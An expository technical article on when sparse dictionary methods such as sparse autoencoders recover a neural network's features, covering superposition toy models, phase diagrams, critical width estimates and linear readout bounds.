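# Predicting When Sparse Dictionary Methods Will Recover a Neural Network's Features

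## What has to be predicted

Researchers use sparse dictionary methods to find out which properties of its input a neural network represents internally. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to break that activity into parts a person can recognise. Most of this work is on language models, with some on image and time-series models. Training dictionaries for a large model takes a lot of computing, and a trained dictionary does not always contain the network's own features. It would be useful to predict before training, from a few statistics of the data and the model, whether the dictionary will contain those features.

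### Activations, features and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number it takes on a given input is its activation. The length of the list, m, is the layer's width. We can also treat the list as a point in an m-dimensional space, called the activation space. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons, so every fragment of text becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space.

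If each neuron responded to one recognisable property, we could understand the layer by labelling its 512 neurons. Some neurons in image models do respond to a single property, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. For example, one of the 512 responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic.

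The usual way around this is to look for features instead of neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "a dog appears", with a value for how strongly the property is present. A feature is sparse if its value is zero on most inputs. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper from the AI company Anthropic that set off most of this research, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Because the definition is vague, any statement about "the number of features" in a model is vague too.

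The working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space and that the directions add up. With n features, values f₁ to fₙ and feature directions w₁ to wₙ, the activation vector h is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

Only this last step is linear. Elhage and colleagues point out that the values themselves are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the input. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the additivity in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They ran an image network on a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both, and the sum of the first two activation vectors was close to the third. Across ten such examples, the match was better than their baseline in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels, where adding two pictures produces a blur.

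The additive model does not fit everything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that some language models place days of the week and months of the year around circles, and that researchers still disagree over whether such a circle is one curved feature or several correlated straight ones. A sparse dictionary can represent features only as straight directions, so a forecast of its success assumes the additive model.

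### Superposition, and what it is not

A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network with n > m features must let some of their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, since a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up part of any active feature that overlaps with it. The overlaps can be slight, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. If the features are sparse, overlapping ones are also seldom active together.

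Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, store red, green and blue in two dimensions by pointing the three directions 120 degrees apart. A dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue lands on the same point, because the green and blue cancel part of the red, so the two colours can't be told apart afterwards. If every colour contains at most two of the three ingredients, each point belongs to only one colour, and three values fit in two dimensions. This restriction excludes colours that contain all three, such as salmon and white.

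*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as being in superposition if every feature's direction overlaps with at least one other in the set, and a single readout can estimate every feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. A readout is any procedure that estimates feature values from activations. (Many papers call it a decoder, which is confusing because half of a sparse autoencoder has the same name.) R² measures the readout's accuracy as the share of a feature's variance that the readout accounts for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

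This definition does not mention neurons, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features, with values f₁ and f₂, have one neuron each, so that their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes the neurons' activations to (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Each neuron now responds to both features, but only because the feature directions no longer line up with the neuron axes. The directions are still perpendicular, so neither feature interferes with the other, and rotating back by 45 degrees recovers the original values exactly.

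The residual stream is the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its output. Nothing in the architecture favours its neuron axes over any others. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that we should expect its coordinates to be polysemantic, with or without superposition.

Even where the neuron axes do matter, training can favour polysemantic neurons without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on/off neuron and four properties, A to D, that never occur together and each predict a different next word. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires on A alone and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires on A and B, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. A network with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but a count of polysemantic neurons is poor evidence of superposition.

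### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues solve the smallest case of real superposition by hand. It has two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a layer with one neuron. The first feature has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. The smallest toy networks of Elhage and colleagues learn this arrangement during training when the features are sparse enough.

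The readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where the ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If neither feature is active, h is 0 and both estimates are right. They are also right if only the first feature is active, which makes h equal 1, or only the second, which makes h equal −1. The readout fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and both estimates are 0.

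That happens with probability p², and the squared error for each feature is then 1, so the average squared error per feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p). Hence

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. Keeping the unexplained variance to at most 5% requires p ≤ 1/21.

Now restrict the readout to a linear one, a straight-line formula in h. The best such formula has an R² equal to the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p), and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), because both features contribute equally to it. The squared correlation is therefore 1/2, for every p. Making the features rarer does not help, since the signal and the interference shrink together. (For features active more than a third of the time, the straight line is actually the better of the two readouts.)

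Prieto and colleagues use the term "non-linear superposition" for features that only a nonlinear readout can recover to the chosen tolerance. This matters for linear probes, a common test for whether a network represents something. A linear probe is a linear formula fitted to predict a labelled property from activations. In this example, the probe would score 0.5 on a feature that a ReLU can recover almost perfectly.

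Sharing the neuron gives a total squared error of 2p², while storing the first feature exactly and ignoring the second gives an error of p if the readout always reports the second as absent. Sharing is therefore better when p is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the readout instead guesses the ignored feature's average value. These thresholds depend on the features firing independently. Sharing would cause no error if the features never fired together, whereas features that always fired together would cancel every time.

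### The sparse autoencoder

The feature directions are given in the toy example but unknown in a trained network. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a large sample of activations to try to learn them. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(Uh + b), where U is a learned matrix and b a learned offset. Each entry of z is called a latent. The decoder then approximates the activation as ĥ = Dz + c, a weighted sum of the columns of D plus a constant. Those columns are the dictionary, and each is a candidate feature direction.

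Training adjusts all of this to minimise a loss, which in Bricken and colleagues' version is the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any one input. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) notes. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent a threshold and sets the latent to zero when it falls below that threshold.

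The dictionary is larger than the layer because, with superposition, a layer of m dimensions can represent more than m features. If it does, older methods such as principal component analysis find too few directions, since they return at most m. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. But when a dictionary has more directions than the layer has dimensions, the same activation can be written as a sum of them in infinitely many ways. Requiring that only a few latents be active narrows the choice.

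There are more powerful algorithms for recovering features than a one-layer encoder. Bricken and colleagues preferred the encoder partly because it scales to billions of activations, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features the network itself cannot use.

Researchers choose both the dictionary size and the average number of active latents, L0, so a dictionary with a million latents is not evidence that the network has a million features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 language models with roughly 16,000 to 1 million latents and target L0 values from 10 to 150. It uses "latent" for what the autoencoder learns, to avoid confusion with the features that the network supposedly has.

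### Three questions

A dictionary can rebuild the activations perfectly and still estimate the features poorly. One example for the one-neuron layer is an autoencoder with two latents, encoder weights +1 and −1, and dictionary directions +1 and −1. Its directions are correct, and it rebuilds h perfectly on every input. When both features fire, h is 0, so both latents and the rebuilt activation are also 0. At p = 1/2, the latents have an R² of zero as estimates of the features.

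"Will a sparse autoencoder work on this model?" is thus really several questions, and they need different kinds of evidence.

One thing to predict is whether training leads the network to superpose features, that is, to represent more features than the layer has dimensions. The clearest evidence comes from training small networks on artificial data with known features, then changing the data's statistics and examining the directions that result. If the network does not superpose features, a dictionary larger than the layer has no additional features to find.

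Could someone who knew the feature directions read the feature values? The answer depends on the features and on what kind of readout is permitted. The network's training no longer matters, and the problem is one of geometry and probability, as in the R² calculation above. Much of the evidence consists of theorems, many from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a mostly-zero list from fewer measurements than it has entries.

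Training a dictionary can fail to find the features' directions even when their values can be read from the activations. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and take independent Gaussian values with equal variance on every input. Anyone who knows the directions can easily read the values. But the cloud of activations is perfectly round, so no algorithm could tell the true pair of directions from any rotated pair. Shi and colleagues accordingly treat reading a feature's value and identifying its direction as separate claims. Evidence for identification has to come from proofs that only one dictionary fits the data, or from experiments where the true directions are known. In a real network they are unknown, so Klindt and colleagues end their procedure by measuring how interpretable the learned directions are, as a substitute for comparing them with the true ones.

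### What a forecast could rest on

The obvious statistics are sparsity, the number of features n and the width m. If every feature is active with the same probability p, an average of k = pn features are active on one input, so 10,000 features with p = 0.005 give k = 50. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe superposition as the regime where k is much smaller than m and m is much smaller than n. Elhage and colleagues use "sparsity" for the probability that a feature is zero, 1 − p, while mathematicians often use it for k, in which case a sparser input has a lower sparsity.

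These few numbers are probably informative. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) find that in toy networks the width needed to represent every feature grows in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor. They also find that how evenly the activity is spread over the features matters. Correlations between features complicate the forecast further. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to compress lists of the words in passages of text. There, the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" improves the estimate, because the presence of one word is evidence for the other. A forecast from p, n and m alone would treat that overlap as noise.

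The dimensionality of the input is a less reliable guide to the number of features. In the toy networks it equals n by construction, because each input coordinate is one feature. Elsewhere features are nonlinear functions of the input, and there can be far more or far fewer of them than coordinates. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) examines a forecasting network that takes in a time series in patches of 16 steps and has a model width of 16 to 128, depending on the dataset. We can't tell from these numbers how many features the network represents.

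A language model's width is also public, but its number of features, n, is unknown. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) estimates n and the features' sparsity for Pythia-410M, an open model of width 1,024, by training sparse autoencoders on it. This is reasonable, but it makes the forecast partly circular, because two of its inputs come from the method whose success is in doubt.

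## Predicting whether a model will superpose features

A network with m dimensions and more than m features can either superpose them or keep only the m most useful, give each a perpendicular direction, and ignore the rest. Training pushes the network towards whichever arrangement has the lower loss, so we can predict superposition by comparing their losses. Researchers have done this in small artificial networks, where they choose the features themselves.

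### The toy model

Most of the results come from a network that Elhage and colleagues designed to isolate this choice. Its input is simply a list of n feature values, f₁ to fₙ. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network squeezes the list into m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

h = f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

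Training adjusts the directions wᵢ and the offsets bᵢ to minimise the average of

L = I₁(f₁ − f̂₁)² + … + Iₙ(fₙ − f̂ₙ)².

The importance Iᵢ determines how much an error on feature i adds to the loss. Real features also differ in importance. For example, a floppy-ear detector matters a lot in a network that classifies dog breeds.

The same vector wᵢ stores the feature and reads it back. Expanding the product shows what the readout receives:

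wᵢ · h = |wᵢ|² fᵢ + (the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ over all other features j).

The sum is the interference. When feature i is inactive, its estimate should be 0, and the ReLU sets any negative interference to 0. A slightly negative bᵢ also removes small positive interference, but it lowers the estimate by |bᵢ| when the feature is active. A network without the ReLU can't remove interference this way. Elhage and colleagues trained one for comparison, and it always kept the m most important features and ignored the others, however sparse the data.

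They then trained ReLU networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 30% less important than the one before it and varying p between runs. With p = 1, the result matched the linear network. As p fell, the less important features began to share dimensions in pairs, with the two features in each pair represented in opposite directions. The most important features kept their own dimensions at first, but in the sparsest runs they shared too. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

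Each feature therefore ends up with a dimension to itself, or sharing dimensions with other features, or dropped, in which case wᵢ shrinks to almost nothing. One number covers all three outcomes:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / (the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all features j, including i).

This is the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. It is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, 2/5 for each of five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane, and 0 for a dropped feature. The fractions can't add up to more than m. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average fraction stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of p, so opposite pairs seem to be an unusually good arrangement for this network.

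### Importance against sparsity

Elhage and colleagues looked for the boundaries between the outcomes in the case of two features and one dimension. They gave the first feature an importance of 1, varied the importance I of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. The boundaries on the resulting map, which they call a phase diagram, are sharp, so a small change in p or I can switch a feature from one outcome to another.

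They also calculated the losses of three candidate arrangements, which are simple to derive if we leave out the offsets. Dropping the second feature gives a loss of I·p/3, because its squared value averages 1/3 when it is active. Dropping the first gives a loss of p/3. If the two features point in opposite directions, errors again arise only when both are active, which has probability p². The smaller value then cancels part of the larger one, and both estimates are off by the smaller value. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so this arrangement gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6.

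For I below 1, sharing the dimension is better than dropping the second feature when p < 2I/(1 + I). If the second feature is one tenth as important as the first, the two share the dimension when p is below 0.18, and the network drops the second otherwise. The threshold is also 0.18 when I = 10, but above it the network drops the first feature and gives the whole dimension to the second.

When the features are equally important, this comparison favours sharing at every p below 1, which overstates the range where sharing is best. Shi and colleagues cite a comment on the original paper in which Tom McGrath calculated the loss exactly and found another arrangement for dense features. In this arrangement, both directions point the same way, with length 1/√2, and the network outputs a blend of the two features. At equal importance, the blend has the lower loss once p exceeds 4/7. The phase diagram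 is reliable only where its list of candidates includes the best arrangement, although this omission affects only features that are active most of the time.

### The kurtosis condition

So far, the values of every active feature have had the same distribution. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) used a different toy network to show that the shape of this distribution also matters. The network's task is to compute the single number v₁f₁² + … + vₙfₙ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each of its m neurons squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up their outputs. It has to calculate with fewer neurons than features, whereas the network of Elhage and colleagues only stores and restores values.

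The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis κ is the average of f⁴ divided by the square of the average of f². It is large for a quantity that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of exactly 3. The average loss is

(κ − 1) × (the sum of (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² over all features) + 2 × (the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all ordered pairs i ≠ j).

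The left-hand term is the loss from giving features the wrong weight, and the right-hand term is the loss from interference. Kurtosis multiplies only the left-hand term, so higher kurtosis increases the loss from dropping a feature relative to the loss from letting directions overlap.

The kurtosis threshold of 3 already appears with two features of importance 1 and a single neuron. If the neuron represents one feature and ignores the other, the loss is κ − 1. If it responds equally to both, with squared weight s for each, the loss is 2(κ − 1)(s − 1)² + 4s². The best s is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), which gives a loss of 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). This is less than κ − 1 exactly when κ > 3. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the same threshold holds for any number of features and neurons, so at a kurtosis of 3 or less, minimizing the loss never requires features to share a neuron.

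If a feature f equals +1 or −1 with probability p/2 each, and 0 otherwise, then f² and f⁴ both average p. Its kurtosis is therefore p/p² = 1/p, and sharing gives a lower loss than dropping when p < 1/3. (Rescaling the feature to variance 1 doesn't change its kurtosis.) In the two-feature example, the loss at p = 0.1 is 3.3 with sharing and 9 with dropping. At p = 1/2, it is 1.33 with sharing and 1 with dropping.

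The threshold differs for other features. If the active values are spread evenly over a range centred on zero, the kurtosis is 9/(5p), and sharing helps when p is below 3/5. If they are Gaussian, the kurtosis is 3/p, and sharing helps at any p below 1. So even in this simple network, predicting whether features will share requires knowing roughly how their active values are distributed, as well as p.

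Features can share dimensions when their kurtosis κ is above 3, but which ones do depends on their importance. Features above an upper importance cutoff get a full dimension, those below a lower cutoff get nothing, and those in between share. The upper cutoff is (κ − 1)/2 times the lower one. For the ±1 features, this ratio is 4.5 at p = 0.1 and 49.5 at p = 0.01. Suppose a network has three neurons and six features, five of them with importance 1. At p = 0.1, the network drops the sixth feature if its importance is below 0.32 and gives it its own dimension if its importance is above 1.9. At p = 0.01, the cutoffs are 0.03 and 2.4. Greater sparsity mostly keeps unimportant features from being dropped, and does much less to make important ones share.

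The kurtosis threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic loss. When Scherlis and colleagues replaced the squaring with a ReLU or a similar smooth function, they found the same general pattern, with an abrupt switch at low kurtosis and a region of sharing at high kurtosis. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues departs further from the theory. With six features in three dimensions, a feature can stay in superposition even if it is orders of magnitude more important than the others. I would expect higher kurtosis to favor superposition in other networks too, but I would not rely on the threshold being 3.

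In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved bounds on how much sharing can reduce the loss in a close relative of Elhage and colleagues' network. Their network has no offsets, its features are symmetric around zero, and it replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube. They measured the reduction relative to a network that always outputs zero. With perpendicular directions, the reduction is proportional to pm, as expected from storing m features. With overlapping directions and a cube, it is proportional to pm³, provided that p is below roughly 1/m³ and there are more than m³ features. For m = 10, this is like storing about 1,000 features instead of 10, up to a constant factor that the proof does not determine. If the power is 1, which makes the network linear, overlapping directions reduce the loss no further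 than perpendicular ones.

### The critical width

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and small cases like these may not show how they behave. Guo and colleagues therefore trained the network of Elhage and colleagues with between 1,000 and 65,536 features, all equally important and equally frequent. Active features took values spread evenly between 0 and 2.

One might expect a network to treat identical features identically. Narrow networks didn't. They split the features into a group with directions of nearly equal length and a group with directions of almost no length. In wider networks the dropped group was smaller, and above a critical width it was gone. (The quadratic network has no such split. When its features are equally important and have a kurtosis above 3, the optimum gives each one m/n of a dimension.)

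Guo and colleagues explain the critical width by comparing the error from dropping a feature with the error from representing it. If the network drops a feature, the best it can do is always output the feature's average value. The expected squared error is then the feature's variance, which is about 4p/3 when p is small and doesn't depend on the layer's width.

The cost of representing a feature comes from interference. On a typical input, k features are active, and each leaks a little into the readouts of all the others. In a layer much narrower than n, the squared overlap between two directions averages about 1/m. The interference on any one readout therefore has a variance of roughly 4k/(3m). Nearly all the features are inactive on any given input, so the network needs a negative offset large enough to keep thousands of silent readouts at zero. The required offset is about √(2 ln(n/k))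 times the standard deviation of the interference. It distorts the features that are active, and the remaining error per feature comes to about

(2/3) · p · (k/m) · ln(n/k).

The loss from representing a feature falls as the layer gets wider. With n = 10,000 and k = 50, p is 0.005 and dropping a feature adds 0.0066 to the loss. The formula gives an added loss of 0.0088 for representing it in a layer of width 100, and 0.0009 at width 1,000.

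The two costs are equal at m = ½ k ln(n/k), but this isn't yet the critical width. Each additional feature also adds interference to the features already there, which doubles the effective price of including it. The estimate for the critical width is therefore

m* ≈ k ln(n/k).

For n = 10,000 and k = 50 this gives 50 × ln 200, or about 265. For k = 100 it gives about 460.

| Features (n) | Active per input (k) | Probability active (p) | k ln(n/k) |
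|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.005 | 265 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 460 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.0005 | 380 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.005 | 2,650 |

The critical width is sensitive to k and much less so to n. Someone who knows k but underestimates n by a factor of ten would predict 265 instead of 380, which is tolerable. Someone who knows only p has a harder problem, because k = pn and an error in n carries over in full. (Compressed sensing has a bound of the same form for reading sparse values back, and *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* applies a similar one to language models.)

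The multiplier in front of k ln(n/k) is the weak part of the estimate. At n = 10,000 and k = 50, Guo and colleagues treat their trained networks as representing every feature from a width of 350 upwards, about a third more than 265. The formula assumes that ln(n/k) is much larger than 1, but here it is only 5.3. A more basic error is that the formula implies the critical width rises when active values vary more, whereas in the experiments it fell. Solving the fuller theory behind the formula numerically gives the correct trend. The overall scaling looks sounder, because the transitions at different values of k lined up when Guo and colleagues divided the widths by k ln(n/k).

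In these experiments, the number of represented features exceeded m on both sides of the critical width, so the critical width is not where superposition starts or stops. Suppose a model represents m features in perpendicular directions and adds one more, pointing opposite to an existing one. The gain is proportional to p and the added interference to p², as with two features in one dimension, so a little superposition is always better than none when features are rare and independent.

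The network starts to represent all of its features at the critical width. Below that width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, so the loss depends only weakly on width. Above it, most of the loss comes from interference, and the loss falls roughly as 1/m. The number of represented features per dimension peaks near the transition. In this example, the peak is about 29 features per dimension if full representation starts at a width of 350.

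Superposition is likely if the features are rare and independent and n exceeds m. Whether some features are missing is a separate prediction, which comparing m with k ln(n/k) helps to make. A missing feature leaves almost no trace in the activations, so no dictionary can recover it from them, however many latents the dictionary has.

### Unequal frequencies

Real features are not equally common. Guo and colleagues also tried frequencies that follow a power law, with the i-th most common feature active in proportion to 1/iᵋ. When ε = 0, all features are equally frequent. When ε = 0.2 and n = 10,000, the most common feature is about five times as frequent as the average. With k fixed, raising ε increased the critical width. As the layer gets wider, the network represents common features before rare ones, and the rarest few need a lot of extra width. Common features also occupy a larger share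 of the dimensions and suffer less interference.

A forecast that uses the average frequency in k ln(n/k) will therefore underestimate the width needed to represent all the features, and the features it wrongly counts as represented will be the rare ones. At exponents much above 1, the forecast is no longer meaningful. With ε = 2, the lengths of the directions vary continuously from long to short, so represented features can't be clearly separated from dropped ones.

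Elhage and colleagues saw the same effect in small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature was active with probability 0.05, the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the other directions moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched to two pairs of opposite directions, which left the rare feature unrepresented.

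The benefit of representing a feature depends on how often that feature is active, while the interference it receives depends on how often the other features are active. Sparsity across all features can therefore favour superposition, because it lowers interference as well as benefit, whereas making a single feature rarer mainly lowers the benefit of representing that feature.

Training often settled on the worse of the two arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. An individual network may not learn the best arrangement, even if that arrangement was calculated correctly.

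### Correlated features

Correlation between features affects which ones share dimensions, and sometimes how many features there are to find. Elhage and colleagues tested sets of features that are always active together and sets in which only one member can be active at a time. Features that never co-occur tended to get opposite directions, which let them share a dimension without interfering with each other, while features that always co-occur got perpendicular directions if there was room. With two sets of ten always-co-occurring features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular and almost all the overlap was between the sets. Such a layer has hardly any superposition on inputs that activate only one of the sets.

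When a network lacked room for co-occurring features, it placed them side by side, and with even less room it merged them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of co-occurring features. Up to about p = 0.05, the network kept six distinct directions, arranged as a hexagon. Between roughly 0.05 and 0.2 it merged first one pair and then two, and from about 0.25 it merged all three. Each merged pair shares one direction, which carries the sum of the two features' values. Once all three pairs have merged, a forecast that counts six features would be wrong, because the activations hold only three.

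Positive correlation can also make overlap useful, as with "December" and "Christmas" in the network that Prieto and colleagues trained. Shi and colleagues describe the feature directions in those experiments as forming clusters and circles when the layer was narrow or when training penalised large weights. The theory for independent features would not predict these shapes, which resemble structures that researchers have reported in language models.

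*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between features that share dimensions only to save space and features that share them because the relationship between them is part of what the network represents. In its example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails lie on a separate axis. Each hand sign takes up 2/3 of a dimension and each coin face takes up 1/2, which fills three dimensions exactly. If features share dimensions because of such a relationship, they may still share them in a wider layer, so comparing n with m can miss the sharing.

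Correlation between features can also change the critical width. Guo and colleagues kept all features interchangeable but made the number active on each input vary more widely around its average. In tests with an average of 20 active features, more variation raised the critical width, presumably because inputs with many active features produce disproportionate interference. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because if all the features were active together or not at all, a single direction could record the on/off state of every one.

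### What the input's dimensionality adds

Outside the toy networks, n needn't equal the input size, but in a few cases the input size sets an upper limit on n. For example, an input of three on/off switches has only eight possible settings, so a layer of eight neurons could dedicate one neuron to each.

The size of the input also limits a linear first layer. If the layer takes in 16 numbers and has a width of 128, its activations can vary in at most 16 dimensions, apart from a constant shift. If the features are the 16 numbers themselves, the layer can represent them without superposition. But the features could be patterns in those numbers. For example, 16 consecutive sensor readings can contain a spike at any of 16 positions or a step up at any of the 15 gaps between them. These 31 patterns share 16 dimensions, so their directions already overlap in the input. The right comparison is then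 between n and 16, because comparing n with 128 would wrongly suggest that the layer could represent all the patterns without overlap.

Later layers apply nonlinear functions, which can create properties that no weighted sum of the inputs expresses. When they do, the size of the input doesn't usefully limit n. A small input is therefore weak evidence that there are few distinct things to represent. Most coordinates of a large input may be redundant or irrelevant to the task, so a large input isn't evidence that there are many.

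Measuring k is likely to improve a forecast more than counting the input's dimensions, n. Elhage and colleagues found that once n is much larger than m, adding features makes little difference to how many the network represents. If k is known, n appears only inside a logarithm in the estimate for the critical width.

### Polysemantic neurons in wide layers

All of these arguments explain sharing by its advantage in the loss, usually because the layer is too narrow. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found an exception, which they call incidental polysemanticity. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the work concerns networks with m ≥ n, where every feature could have its own perpendicular direction. A neuron's random initial weights may align it slightly with several features, and training can strengthen all of those connections. A sparsity penalty on activations, or noise added during training,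 can make the arrangement persist. Lecomte and colleagues established this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

A rough calculation suggests how common such accidents might be. If each of n features were assigned at random to one of m neurons, the expected number of pairs of features sharing a neuron would be n(n − 1)/(2m). For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs, and bringing it below one would take nearly 5,000 neurons. Real training doesn't assign features at random like this, but the example shows that a layer can have ten times as many neurons as features and still end up with some polysemantic neurons.

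Lecomte and colleagues' result weakens a forecast based on layer width only when the layer is wide enough for every feature. Superposition is then unnecessary, but individual neurons may still respond to several features. If a layer has far fewer dimensions than the features it represents, some of the features' directions must still overlap.

Counting polysemantic neurons is a poor way to check the forecast, because neurons can be shared for reasons other than superposition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares the neurons that respond most strongly to different classes of text in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For a dataset with two classes, the top 30% of neurons for one class overlapped with the top 30% for the other by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for two random selections of that size. The extra overlap could come from a layer with too few dimensions for its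 features, from random initialization, or from neurons that respond to something the two classes have in common. Telling these apart requires the feature directions and a count of how many features a readout can recover. Only a count above m would show that the layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

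## Predicting whether feature values could be read back if the directions were known

Suppose we knew a layer's true feature directions, w₁ to wₙ, and wanted to recover the feature values f₁ to fₙ from an activation vector h. This is easier than the problem a sparse autoencoder faces, because nobody knows the true directions in a trained network and the autoencoder must learn them too. If a readout that uses the true directions can't separate the features, a sparse autoencoder is unlikely to separate them.

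### Why overlaps are unavoidable

Give every direction a length of 1 and write all the overlaps wᵢ · wⱼ in a table with n rows and n columns. The n diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to n, and this is also the sum of the table's eigenvalues. Because the directions lie in m dimensions, at most m eigenvalues are nonzero. If m numbers sum to n, their squares sum to at least n²/m. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of all the entries in the table, so subtracting the diagonal leaves

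the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all ordered pairs i ≠ j ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

There are n(n − 1) such pairs, which gives an average squared overlap of at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two feature directions, and it can't be smaller than the square root of that average:

μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

This is the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues derive in the same way. For red, green and blue in a plane, the bound is 1/2. Directions 120 degrees apart have exactly this overlap, so no other arrangement of three directions in the plane has a lower coherence. For a million features in a layer of width 4,096, the bound is 0.0156. Once n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m, so adding more features barely raises it.

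A linear readout can measure each feature along a vector bᵢ other than the feature's own direction, chosen to avoid the other features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that if each readout vector is scaled to respond with 1 to its own feature, the average squared interference has the same lower limit, (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), whatever vectors the readout uses.

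Random directions come very close to this limit on average, but their largest overlap is much higher, because a million directions form about 500 billion pairs and some of those pairs will overlap far more than average. At width 4,096, the coherence of a million random directions is roughly 0.12, more than seven times the Welch bound.

### How the interference adds up

When a readout measures feature i along its own direction, the interference is the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ over all other features j. If at most k features are active and their values lie between −1 and 1, this sum has at most k nonzero terms, each at most μ in magnitude, so the error is at most kμ. With ten active features, this bound is 0.16 at the Welch bound and 1.2 for the random directions. Since 1.2 is larger than any feature value, the bound guarantees nothing useful for the random directions.

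By this argument, keeping every error below ε requires a coherence of at most ε/k. Since coherence falls only as 1/√m, doubling k requires four times the width. This is where the k² in the theory of linear readouts comes from.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that even the best linear readout needs a width that grows as k², up to logarithmic factors. They require a single linear map to estimate every feature to within ε on every input that has at most k active features with values between −1 and 1. A width proportional to k² ln(n)/ε² is enough. For a fixed ε that isn't too small, a width of at least order (k²/ln k) ln(n/k) is necessary.

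The proof of the lower limit uses the matrix of responses bᵢ · wⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most m. By an older theorem, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if m is too small, every group of about n/(4k) features contains a pair with interference above ε/k. A counting argument from graph theory then shows that some feature receives interference of that size from at least 2k others. At least k of these push its estimate in the same direction, and an input that activates only those k produces an error above ε.

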